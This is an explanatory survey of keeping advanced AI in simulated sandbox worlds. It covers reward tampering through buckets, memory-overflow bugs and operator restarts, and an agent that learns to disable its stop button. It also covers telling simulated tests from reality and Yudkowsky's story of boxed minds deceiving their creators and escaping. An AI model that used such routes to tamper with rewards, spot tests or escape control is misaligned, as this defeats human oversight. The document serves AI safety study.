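# Sandboxing an advanced AI in a constructed world whose rules it can change

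## What it means to build a world for an AI

A constructed world is an artificial environment, usually a computer simulation, in which people run an AI so that its actions have no direct effect outside. The AI may steer a body through simulated rooms or move a marker around a board of squares, and everything it observes comes from a program. Some philosophers and engineers have proposed keeping powerful AI systems in such worlds, at least until their makers know how they behave. The proposal depends on the world continuing to work as designed, including the part that gives the AI its reward.

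Building a world for an AI extends the older computing practice of sandboxing. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a controlled environment that gives an untrusted program only a few essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. If the program requests a file it isn't allowed to have, the request fails. A constructed world also gives the AI things to find, so it may request a file and receive one the designers wrote, or turn its camera and see a street that does not exist. This world may be false, like the street, or only partial, like a faithful copy of an office with nothing beyond its walls.

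A sandbox and a constructed world overlap. According to TechTarget's *sandbox (software testing and security)*, a sandbox looks like a complete system to the software inside it, and more advanced malware can check for one before running. Anyone building a world for a capable AI would also want a sandbox around it, because simulating a street does not stop a program from opening a network connection.

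Developers build these worlds to train an AI system and to watch it in many invented situations before they release it into real ones. An AI that learns by trial and error makes many errors, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that gathering such experience can be expensive, slow or high-stakes in fields like clinical trials and autonomous systems. A constructed world can also make it safer to interrupt a robot. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed a stop button that reroutes a robot's sensors and motor commands to a virtual copy of its surroundings, where the task and the reward continue, so that the robot never learns to associate the button with lost reward. They tested this in a small simulated grid.

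The comparison with *The Matrix*, the 1999 film whose characters live in a simulation without knowing it, goes back at least to the philosopher David Chalmers, who lists a 2003 essay on the film among his *papers on AI and computation*. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood 2009) summarises a talk Chalmers gave in October 2009, in which he proposed creating AI in simulated worlds, letting no outside information in, and allowing "no red pills", the film's means of leaving the simulation. Chalmers published the argument in 2010 and conceded that no useful world of this kind could be perfectly sealed. The same year, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed raising AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe they were human. Riedl and Harrison use the film's name for what happens to their robot when it is interrupted.

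### Reinforcement learning and its fixed rules

Much of the argument about constructed worlds uses the language of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The standard description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. One of the small test boards in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a simple example. It is a garden where tomato plants dry out and the agent waters a plant by walking onto its square.

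The states are all the arrangements the world can be in. In the garden, a state consists of where the agent stands and which plants are wet. The actions are what the agent can do, here a step in one of four directions. A transition rule, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In the garden, the agent moves, the plant beneath it becomes wet, and every wet plant has a 3% chance of drying. A reward rule, $r(s, a)$, gives a number at each step, which here depends on how many plants look watered. The last part is the discount $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

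A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Its value is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Suppose the garden has ten plants, all wet at the start, and gives one point per step for each plant that looks wet, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the agent stands still on bare soil, the expected reward at step $t$ is $10 \times 0.97^t$, so the value of idling is $10/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.97)$, or about 252. No policy can do better than ten points at every step forever, which has a value of $10/(1 - 0.99)$, or 1,000. An agent that makes sensible rounds of the plants gets a value between these two.

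The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts reward when it chooses an action. Designers can set it by ending every run after a fixed number of steps or by choosing the discount factor $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the "effective horizon". With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 10 steps, and a reward's weight halves in fewer than 7. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls such an agent "myopic".

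The agent usually starts without knowing the transition rule and has to learn from what happens. Q-learning, the method in Riedl and Harrison's experiment, keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. It corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

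Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. After the agent acts, the world affects this formula only through the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Other things being equal, a point from watering a plant therefore has the same effect on the estimate as a point from any other source.

In this formalism, no action can change the rules or the agent. Chen and colleagues assume that the transition and reward rules are the same at every step, so an action can select among the outcomes the rules allow but cannot change the rules. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the usual theoretical agent to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and need not consider whether something in the game will alter their own brain. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly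 describes AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could generate, as acting from outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this separation of agent from environment the typical assumption in single-agent learning.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as external to the agent by definition, even when it happens inside the same robot, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable way to pose a problem, but an engineer cannot use it to tell whether a given machine meets the condition. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe that real feedback comes from something in the same physical world as the agent, such as a supervisor or a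 running program, so the agent's actions may influence it. Their alternative formalism adds a corruption function between the true feedback and the feedback that reaches the agent. In their simulator, the current reward is the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its reward by pushing them.

### What lies beneath the world

The top layer of a constructed world is its objects, such as the soil and plants in the garden. Beneath them is the simulator program, which contains the transition rule and often the reward rule too. A tomato plant in the garden is an entry in a table, and it dries because a line of code draws a random number and changes the entry. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the typical reward function as a program running on a nearby computer.

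The simulator in turn needs a computer with memory to hold the table, an operating system, and whatever sandbox the designers have put around the program. The computer depends on operators, who start and stop the runs, read the results, fix bugs, and in some designs decide part of the reward by rating what the agent did. The simulator and everything it depends on, including the operators, belong to the outer world.

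Each layer works only while the one beneath it does. A plant dries at 3% because the program makes it so, the program runs correctly while the memory keeps what was stored there, and the memory keeps it while somebody pays for the electricity. Designers want influence to run upward through this stack, from the operators to the plants, but some must also run downward. The agent's actions have to reach the simulator as input, and some record of its behaviour has to reach people, or there would be no point in running the world.

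The agent's own program also runs in the lower layers, often on the same machine as the simulator, although the Markov decision process treats it as separate from everything else. Most of the reward channel, the physical and software path that computes and delivers the reward, is in the lower layers too. In the garden, this path starts with how the plants look to the agent, passes through the code that counts the wet-looking ones, and ends as a number in memory that the learning algorithm reads. The agent can't see any of the machinery as such from inside the world. It can learn about its world only through its interface, the statistical relation between its actions and what it then observes.

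Riedl and Harrison's stop button depends on a lower layer, the code that reroutes the agent's senses. They assume the agent can neither observe nor modify this code, and they write that their technique would offer no safety guarantee if an agent could do both.

### Three ways to change a rule

The designers of a world expect the agent to earn its reward within a certain set of states, actions and rules, called the intended frame. The agent makes a rule change whenever it alters how its world behaves or how its reward is produced, instead of acting within the existing rules.

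Collecting points in an unintended way does not by itself count as changing a world's rules. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these older test boards and includes a boat-race world where an agent can earn points by looping over the same arrow tiles without ever finishing a lap. The designers wrote a poor reward rule, but the agent does not change it.

The garden also contains a bucket. When the agent walks onto the bucket's square, every plant looks watered, as if the agent had put the bucket over its head, but the plants go on drying as before. This is a lawful act within the world, because the program is doing what its code specifies. Leike and colleagues included the bucket deliberately, to represent the sort of object a designer might fail to plan for. The act alters the connection between the plants and the count, so the agent receives the full ten points a step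 while the soil dries. An agent can also lawfully change how the world itself behaves. If the garden had a valve that slowed the drying, turning it would change the plants and leave the sensors alone. There is no settled vocabulary for such cases. Leike and colleagues classify the bucket as reward gaming, while *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* labels it observation or reward tampering.

Other rule changes exploit flaws in the simulator. If the garden's program failed to check for the edge of the board, a step off the last column might write the agent's position into neighbouring memory that holds the count of watered plants. An agent that accidentally stepped off the edge would see its reward jump. It would have used only the four permitted steps, but the program would be doing something its programmers never specified, whereas in the bucket example the program behaved as specified.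 Everitt and colleagues cite a real flaw this serious, a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by performing a particular sequence of moves. They describe an agent using the bug to set its own score only as a possibility.

An agent can also affect its world through the machine or the people outside. Suppose the operators restart the garden, with all ten plants wet, whenever the agent has stood in one bare corner for fifty steps, because they mistake this for a crash. The agent can then restore the plants by standing in the corner, without using a bucket or a bug. With the figures used above, idling in that corner is worth about 554, compared with 252 for idling anywhere else. A Q-learning agent could learn this without representing the operators, provided that its observations distinguish how long it has waited and its estimates count reward from after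 the restart.

It is harder for an agent in the garden to reach the computer running the simulation. The agent can only move in four directions, so it cannot write to memory unless a flaw in the simulator lets it. An agent that writes code or types commands has a much more direct route to the computer, and one that talks to its operators can ask them to change something.

Whether any of these acts counts as a rule change depends on where one draws the boundary of the world. Everitt and colleagues write that, for an agent dealing with the world at large, it may be useful to let the state of a Markov decision process be the state of the entire universe. On that description, the bucket, the overwritten memory and the operators' restart are ordinary transitions under unchanging laws of physics, and each leads to a state with its own reward. The designers intend the world to be a smaller process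 that they have marked off inside the larger one, but the Q-learning formula doesn't include the boundary between the two.

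## How to build a world the agent cannot tell from the real one

Riedl and Harrison's 2017 stop-button experiment is an early toy example of moving an agent between a real setting and a constructed one. Even the "real" room was a small grid on a computer, so it was easy to copy perfectly. The experiment is still useful because its rewards are simple enough to check by hand and show what the copy has to get right.

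A robot that keeps learning while it works earns less reward when an operator presses the button and drives it away. The robot sometimes tries random actions. If one happens to block access to the button, the robot earns more on that run, and the learning rule raises the value of the actions that led there. The robot does not need to know what a button is, and the rule would reinforce locking the operator's door in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong described this problem in 2016 and proposed changing the learning rule so that interruptions do not lower earlier estimates. Riedl and Harrison objected that the method depends on a schedule that engineers must find by experiment. They also considered giving the robot extra reward for lost time, but too little leaves the incentive in place and too much gives the robot a reason to seek interruption.

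Their own solution reroutes the robot to a virtual copy of the room without changing the learning rule. The physical machine halts, and the operator takes control of it. The copy has to deliver data in the same form as the real sensors, and its task has to be about as hard as the real one. The robot could come to associate the button with lost reward if the virtual task were harder, or learn to press the button itself if it were easier.

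Returning the agent to the real world is harder than moving it into the virtual one, because the operator may have left the robot far from its work, and the walk back earns no reward. Riedl and Harrison split the return into two phases. In the first, the program runs as two copies. One stays in the virtual room, still collecting reward and learning. The other uses a frozen policy to walk the physical robot back, and does not learn from the walk. The second phase begins when the physical robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward it has ever observed. The software then transfers what the virtual copy learned to the physical robot and deletes the virtual copy.

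### What the grid experiment found

In the experiment, the agent gets 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walks a circuit and sometimes touches the button, which the agent can disable by going to the button's cell. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
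|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions begin only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, virtual room and two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| Same, but without the two-phase return | 9,758 | No |

The agent loses 11 points for each step it spends outside the goal cell, the 10 it would have earned there and a 1-point deduction. Disabling the button takes two steps, so it lowers the score by 22 points. With an ordinary button this is worthwhile, because an agent that accepts the interruptions gets only 5,655. With the virtual room and the two-phase return, the incentive reverses, because leaving the button alone brings 9,967 (a perfect score less three steps) and disabling it would bring 9,945 (a perfect score less five).

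The agent in the last row is unsafe even though it left the button alone. Without the two-phase return it scores 9,758, and disabling the button should still bring about 9,945, but the agent did not find those extra 187 points in 10,000 trials. Riedl and Harrison then moved the button by one cell and set the reward outside the goal to zero. In this layout the agent without the two-phase return disabled the button every time and scored 9,970, while the agent with the full method still left it alone. They attribute the difference to the button's distance from the goal. During an interruption, the agent's records show it in the goal cell collecting points, and some of that value spreads to neighbouring cells. In the first layout, this happened to hide the points the agent lost by walking back.

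With the full method, the agent received a reward of 9,967, most of it in the real room and some in the copy. The physical robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back. The total would have been roughly 7,100 if the trial had been scored by the robot's real position. The method works because the agent learns from the higher figure.

Riedl and Harrison did not prove that the method always works, and their grid had only one source of positive reward. In a richer task, the virtual copy and the physical robot might be in different places when the software rejoins them, so the agent would suddenly jump from one place to another. A Q-learning agent has no model of which state follows which, so it would not detect anything strange. Riedl and Harrison expect an agent with such a model to treat rare jumps as noise. That seems plausible for a simple learner, but a more capable one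 might look for a pattern in them.

### Two worlds with one interface

Riedl and Harrison reproduced the whole room, which is feasible for a grid but not for a city. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) asked how much of a world a tester has to simulate. Their title alludes to the philosopher's brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with all the signals it would have received from a body. They point out that a simulation for a simple robot could include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but almost none of that would affect what the robot senses.

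Their theory starts from the interface, which they define without mentioning what lies behind it. Let $a_0, a_1, \dots$ be the agent's actions and $y_0, y_1, \dots$ the outcomes it receives, where an outcome can include both an observation and a reward. The interface is the collection of probabilities

$$p(y_0, \dots, y_t \mid a_0, \dots, a_t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

For each possible sequence of actions, the interface specifies the probability of each possible sequence of outcomes. Later actions cannot affect earlier outcomes. The interface does not include the agent's policy, so it works for agents of any ability.

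A world model is a candidate for what lies behind the interface. It consists of hidden states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ that carry forward everything in the past that matters to the next outcome. Rosas and colleagues work mostly with a kind of world model called a transducer, a machine that takes in an action, gives out an outcome and updates its memory. One rule, $\kappa(y, s' \mid a, s)$, gives the probability of outcome $y$ and next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Adding up over all the paths the hidden states could take recovers the interface:

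$$p(y_0, \dots, y_t \mid a_0, \dots, a_t) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_{t+1}} p(s_0) \prod_{\tau=0}^{t} \kappa(y_\tau, s_{\tau+1} \mid a_\tau, s_\tau)$$

The Markov decision process is a special case in which the agent sees the state. Every interface has at least one transducer, and usually many, since a machine that stores everything that has happened would be one.

A small example shows how two worlds can share an interface. An agent can pull a cord or wait, and it sees only whether a lamp is lit. In the first world, each pull flips a hidden bit that sets whether the lamp is lit. In the second, each pull moves a wheel to the next of its positions, numbered 0 to 3, and the lamp is lit at 1 and 3. Both lamps start dark, with the wheel at 0. If the agent pulls, pulls, waits and pulls, the wheel goes to 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the lamp in both worlds is lit, dark, dark and lit. In both worlds the lamp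 is lit exactly when the number of pulls is odd, so any sequence of actions gives the agent the same observations in each.

Now suppose the agent wants to know which world it is in. By Bayes' rule, its odds after a history $h$ of actions and outcomes are

$$\frac{P(\text{bit} \mid h)}{P(\text{wheel} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{bit})}{P(\text{wheel})} \times \frac{p(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{actions, bit})}{p(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{actions, wheel})}$$

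The last fraction is always 1, so the odds never change. No experiment's result favours either world, so a cleverer agent can't tell them apart by designing better experiments or drawing more from the results. For this reason, Rosas and colleagues write that a compressed world could in principle be indistinguishable from a full simulation, however smart or powerful the agent.

This result has two limits. First, the agent's odds that its world is constructed stay where they began, which could be anywhere, so an agent that already thought a constructed world likely, perhaps from reading about AI testing, would go on thinking so. Second, the designer has to know the interface exactly, including how it responds to actions that nobody has tried. Even with two actions and two outcomes, there are four possible action-outcome pairs at each step and more than a trillion possible histories after 20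 steps, too many for anyone to measure. In practice, a designer has to derive the interface from a theory of how the real setting works, so errors in the theory can carry over into the copy.

### Shrinking the world

When a designer does have a full model, Rosas and colleagues describe how to reduce it. The usual method is bisimulation, which merges two states if, for every action, they give the same outcome probabilities and the same chances of moving into each group of merged states. On the wheel, positions 0 and 2 pass this test, as do 1 and 3. Merging each pair reduces the wheel to the two states of the single bit.

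Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. For example, suppose a machine ignores its input and has three states. The first shows heads forever, and the second shows tails forever. The third tosses a fair coin, shows the result, and moves to the matching state. No two of these states behave alike, so bisimulation keeps all three. But from outside, starting in the third state looks exactly like starting in one of the other two at random, so a two-state machine with a random starting state is enough.

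More generally, a state is redundant when its predictions are a weighted sum of the predictions of other states. Some of the weights may have to be negative, so Rosas and colleagues use generalised transducers, whose "probabilities" add up to one but can fall below zero. Practical algorithms can reduce any generalised transducer to the minimum number of states. The outcome probabilities are still correct, but nobody can watch the hidden world unfold, because a state cannot be sampled with a probability of −0.1. The operators may therefore be unable to interpret the most efficient model.

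Another reduction works from the agent's side. It groups histories that lead to the same predictions for every future course of action, and these groups become the states of what Rosas and colleagues call the ε-transducer. The lamp has two such states, one for an even number of pulls and one for an odd number. Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the smallest model whose state predicts as well as the whole past does while drawing only on that past. It therefore marks the limit of what any agent could learn through that interface. An agent at the lamp can learn whether the number of pulls is odd, but it can never learn that there is a wheel.

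The trade-off matters in a constructed world because people build such worlds to watch what an agent does. Suppose position 2 of the wheel also opened a gas valve in the next room, out of the agent's sight. The reduction preserves only what the agent receives, and the valve sends it nothing, so the one-bit world leaves the valve out. A tester who ran only that world would never learn that the agent tends to leave the gas on. To let the tester see this, the designer would have to keep the valve in the model and use more memory.

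A tester may also want to run a world backwards to find where a failure began. The wheel allows this, because its present position and the last action determine its previous position. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either move the top card of a deck to the back or shuffle the deck. This world cannot run in reverse, but it could if the shuffle were replaced by moving the back card to the top. They also show how to calculate the likely starting states of worlds that can't run in reverse from what happened later.

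*From monoliths to modules*, a follow-up by Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), proposes making large worlds easier to understand by splitting them into parts. Their running example is a solar-powered Mars rover. One part turns motor commands into camera images, another produces the weather, and a third calculates the battery voltage from the sunlight and the power the motors use. Each part has its own small memory, and an operator can inspect each part separately. Their method covers only networks in which outputs never feed back into inputs. A world with an agent in it has at least one feedback loop, because the agent chooses its next action based on what it has just observed.

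### Worlds that models generate

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used another AI model as the world. The agent issues a command, and a language model writes the response a real computer might give. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the simulator is a separate model from the agent, and it simulated some 4,000 software environments that it had not been trained on. It was less faithful when the starting state it received, $s_0$ in the formula above, lacked detail. Agents trained in wholly invented but self-consistent worlds still did better at real search tasks, so a training world can be useful without closely resembling the real one. *EnvSimBench* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically measured how faithful such simulators are. Its test gives a model the current state, an action and the code that carries out the action, and asks for the next state and the feedback. This amounts to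 asking for $\kappa$, and the correct answer comes from actually running a program.

OpenAI has come closest to building a world that a model cannot tell from the real one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to see how an unreleased model would behave as a coding agent inside the company. Such an agent makes hundreds of calls to outside tools, which depend on files and services that keep changing. Rebuilding all of that exactly may be infeasible, and running the untested model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So they had a language model invent the tools' responses, using the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

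They then showed another model two versions of a session's final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference. This result is impressive, but it covers one judge looking at one turn, while the theorem in *AI in a vat* covers every possible judge and every sequence of actions, including those of an agent that deliberately tests its surroundings. Simulators do much worse when they have to invent a conversation from the beginning. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare simulated audits with real use. It ranked the audit as more realistic 2% of the time, and 7% after they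 had spent extra computation on realism.

A generated world can be informative even if the agent could easily tell it from the real one. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict what a robot would do in hazardous scenes. The simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand on the way. Rebuilding the scenes with physical props produced the unsafe behaviour that the video model had predicted. However, an agent may learn shortcuts that succeed only under the generated world's mistaken dynamics, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing the agent and the generated world together.

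### Minds outside the physics

In all these designs the agent's program is separate from the world it acts in. Chalmers discussed this separation in 2010 as one of two ways to build a virtual world. One process runs a fairly simple physics while another runs the minds, which is how most virtual worlds already work. The other way is to simulate physics in enough detail that the inhabitants' brains are part of the simulated world, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

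The second arrangement takes less computation, and Chalmers noticed that it also affects safety. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains there. He suggested that they would probably become dualists, believing that the mind is separate from the physical world, and they would be right about their own world. An AI that wanted to make itself more intelligent by editing its own machinery would not find that machinery anywhere in its world.

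In terms of transducers, the agent's memory is not part of any state $s$. The agent in the tomato garden can walk to every square of the board, but none of the squares holds its table of estimates. Chalmers saw that inhabitants might get around this by building computers inside their world and designing new AI systems on them. Those systems would be made of the world's own matter, and their makers could edit them freely, though the speed of the simulation would limit them. To let the original minds improve themselves, the designers would have to give them some special access to their own processes, which would remove the protection.

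### The part the agent must not reach

The minds Chalmers describes are not part of the simulated world, but are still in the memory of the computer that runs it. Their separation protects them only while nothing they do inside the world can reach that memory. The rerouting code in Riedl and Harrison's design needs the same protection. Without it, they write, "no safety guarantees are possible using this technique".

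Rosas and colleagues assume in their definitions that the sets of actions and outcomes are fixed at the start and that, as in a Markov decision process, no action can change the rule $\kappa$ that connects them. No theorem about interfaces can show that a given program has the interface its designers specified.

The two lamp worlds are identical on paper but can differ when they run on a machine. Suppose one programmer builds the first world by storing a single bit, and another builds the second by storing the wheel's position and a log of pulls. The log has room for 1,000 entries, and the next location in memory happens to hold the lamp's brightness. The 1,001st pull writes past the end of the log, and from then on the lamp stays lit whatever the agent does. On the 1,002nd pull, the lamp goes dark in the bit world but stays lit in the wheel world, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is no longer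 1. An agent that keeps pulling that long can tell which program it is in, and in the wheel world it has also changed a rule using only the cord.

The proof of indistinguishability is correct, but it applies only to programs that follow the interface the designers specified, in which nothing special happens at the 1,001st pull. The designers could describe the faulty program exactly by adding a count of pulls to the state, and then compress that description. No agent could tell the resulting smaller world from the faulty one, and the lamp in the smaller world would also stick after 1,001 pulls. A complete interface makes the copy faithful, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing how its world behaves.

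Even without bugs, real interfaces are incomplete because the agent's actions can influence its later observations through the people outside, as in the garden that its operators restart. Neither the bit nor the wheel includes this path. To describe the whole interface, the designers would need to model their own reactions to the agent.

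## Whether the agent can be kept from learning that its world is constructed

If a constructed world looks and responds exactly as a real one would, what the agent observes there does not change its estimate of the odds that the world is constructed. That estimate depends on what the agent had already learned. Jacob Cannell's proposals, from 2010 and 2022, try to keep it low by raising an AI from infancy in a world where nobody has heard of simulations.

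### Raising an AI that believes it is human

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Cannell described "the Matrix in reverse", in which a community of AIs would grow up in a virtual universe and believe, with good reason, that they were human. They would not try to escape, because they would not believe there was anything to escape from. The operators could pause and rewind the world and hear an inhabitant's thoughts as speech. In his default version, they would never contact the inhabitants openly and would intervene only through dreams, small changes to the scenery, or minor characters they temporarily controlled.

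Cannell also wanted these AIs to do useful work, such as research on faster computers and on copying human minds into machines. That conflicts with the secrecy, because a society that studies computers will probably think of simulations eventually. He suggested changing the scientific evidence inside the world so that AI would look much further off, or dividing the work between a world with primitive computers and another where brains appear far more powerful than ours. He accepted that too much of this would make the research less useful outside. He also expected inhabitants who ran much faster than humans to be harder to monitor and more likely to notice flaws.

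His second proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), drops the research but still hides from the agents that their world is constructed. A simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", is for testing AI designs. The simplest would be a text adventure in which a language model describes each scene, and the most elaborate would look like the Matrix, usually with a fantasy setting. The agents would not even have the words "computation" and "simulation". Magic would replace engineering, since a system of spells can be a hard intellectual puzzle and can include counterparts of nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. The designers could then see what an agent does once it has discovered something dangerous. In one final test, the agent that has won control of the world chooses between keeping its power forever and giving up its life to revive everyone else. Agents are born and die in the simbox,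 and for the riskier ones only a score, or nothing at all, leaves it.

Cannell puts the risk of escape "near epsilon", meaning almost zero, because what a mind has learned limits what it can do. He argues that a genius such as Einstein or John von Neumann, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. On this view, a powerful learning algorithm becomes dangerous only when it can draw on the knowledge of a technological civilisation. He concedes that an AI with somewhat superhuman abilities could be hard to contain if it had absorbed much of the internet and knew about simulations. Its knowledge would also spoil the test, so he advises against putting such an AI in a simbox.

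An agent can suspect a test without knowing what a computer is. If it expects a god to judge its life, it has a selfish reason to behave well, so the people watching learn little from its kindness. Cannell considers this a bigger problem than escape, because human societies have repeatedly come to believe in some form of judgement after death. In 2010 he toyed with the idea of a world whose god issues commands and promises heaven. By 2022 he wanted religions without such a judgement, or with a morality so arbitrary that it had almost nothing to do with helping others.

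The village example gives good reason to doubt that an agent would plan an escape, but less reason to rule out accidents. An agent that kept pulling the cord in the faulty lamp world would change a rule after 1,001 pulls, whether or not it had a word for "program". Another problem is that simboxes evaluate designs, while Cannell's plan includes a final training run outside the box. The resulting agent will have the knowledge that the test subjects lacked. Developers would have to assume that a design which produces kind agents when they don't know about simulations also produces kind agents when they have read about them.

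The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's 2012 reply to Chalmers, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, went further. It argued that high intelligence could not arise in a closed system, because intelligence depends on rich sensory and motor contact with the outside world. If so, a sealed AI would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. This may be true of a mind with nothing to do, but a simbox gives its agents bodies, neighbours and a lifetime of experience. Heylighen's argument would apply to them only if simulated experience taught a mind much less than real experience does. The agents described earlier, which did better at real search tasks after training in invented software worlds, are evidence against that, at least for narrow skills. If he were right, the simbox would also have little use, because no mind dangerous enough to need testing could develop in it.

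### A message in the stars

In 2008, two years before Cannell's first proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, published *That Alien Message*, a short story that became a standard objection to such schemes. In the story, humans are the minds in the box. Stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. Over about seven weeks they deliver 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a single picture, then stop for ten years. Researchers study the picture during that time and arrive at two rival theories, one of which treats it as a view of a five-dimensional world. The second picture fits that theory. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

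Thousands of years later, the humans make out creatures using tentacles to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer in the creatures' world. They decide not to look for bugs, in case they accidentally shut themselves down, and they pretend to be stupid. Eventually they persuade the creatures to give them internet access, break into some servers, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The period from the first conversation to the end lasts three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans live about sixty billion times faster.

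A common answer is that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much. Yudkowsky agrees and states the limit: one more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses holding a share $q$ of an agent's probability predict that the next star will brighten, and that all the others predict it will dim. With probability $q$ the star brightens, and the agent discards a share $1-q$. With probability $1-q$ it dims, and the agent discards a share $q$. The expected loss is

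$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and it reaches one half only when the hypotheses split evenly. Twenty even splits are enough to single out one hypothesis from 1,048,576 equally likely ones. Each picture in the story has over four million bits, although many of them repeat what the others already imply. The limit is real, but it is very generous.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that real reasoners come nowhere near the limit of what can be inferred from their observations. Reaching it would take Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simple ones, and needs infinite computing power. In his view, even Einstein used only a tiny share of what his observations implied. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might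 not be the theory it favoured most.

He adds that a bit gives an agent no information about a quantity if the two have zero correlation across the worlds the agent thinks probable. The hidden bit and the hidden wheel in the correctly built lamp worlds meet this condition, but a world written by people rarely does. Its languages and stories resemble human ones, and its spell for destroying cities exists because the designers were thinking of nuclear weapons. Each resemblance correlates with something in the outer world, and a good enough reasoner could in principle learn from it.

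### How much an agent could infer in practice

Cannell discussed the story in the comments under his 2010 post. He pointed out that its plot needs a large and obvious signal from outside. If information enters a world only while the designers are building it, and afterwards only flows out, the inhabitants will see nothing like the story's flickering stars. He added that humans are probably in a simulation too, and that he doubted our universe contains enough information for us to learn much about what lies outside it.

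That is a fair criticism of the plot, but Cannell's own designs break the rule. In his 2010 design, the operators send dreams, and in 2022 he allows human players to enter the world and guide the agents' early training. Chalmers raised the same worry about information leaking in. One commenter also objected that a simulator which approximates its physics leaves traces for the inhabitants to find. Cannell's 2022 article partly answers this by arguing that a mind that grew up in a cartoon would find cartoon physics normal. That answers the objection for crude graphics but not for inconsistencies, which could arise because his simboxes save computation by simulating in detail only what the agents observe.

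Other commenters thought the people outside were the weak point. One expected the AI to persuade its creators to release it, and Cannell replied that the AI would first have to believe that it had creators. Another compared the scheme to ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant and manipulative adult. That comparison assumes the adult knows there are children to manipulate, whereas Cannell wants to keep the AI from knowing that its creators exist.

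His other reply concerns computation. In the same thread, he wrote that "Intelligence is not magic" and that the humans in the story have half a billion years to think. In 2022 he allowed that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. He estimated that this would take about as much computation as a whole human civilisation, which the operators would hardly overlook. This seems to be the strongest part of his case, because operators can ration computing power, but it requires that the agent cannot get more from the machine it runs on.

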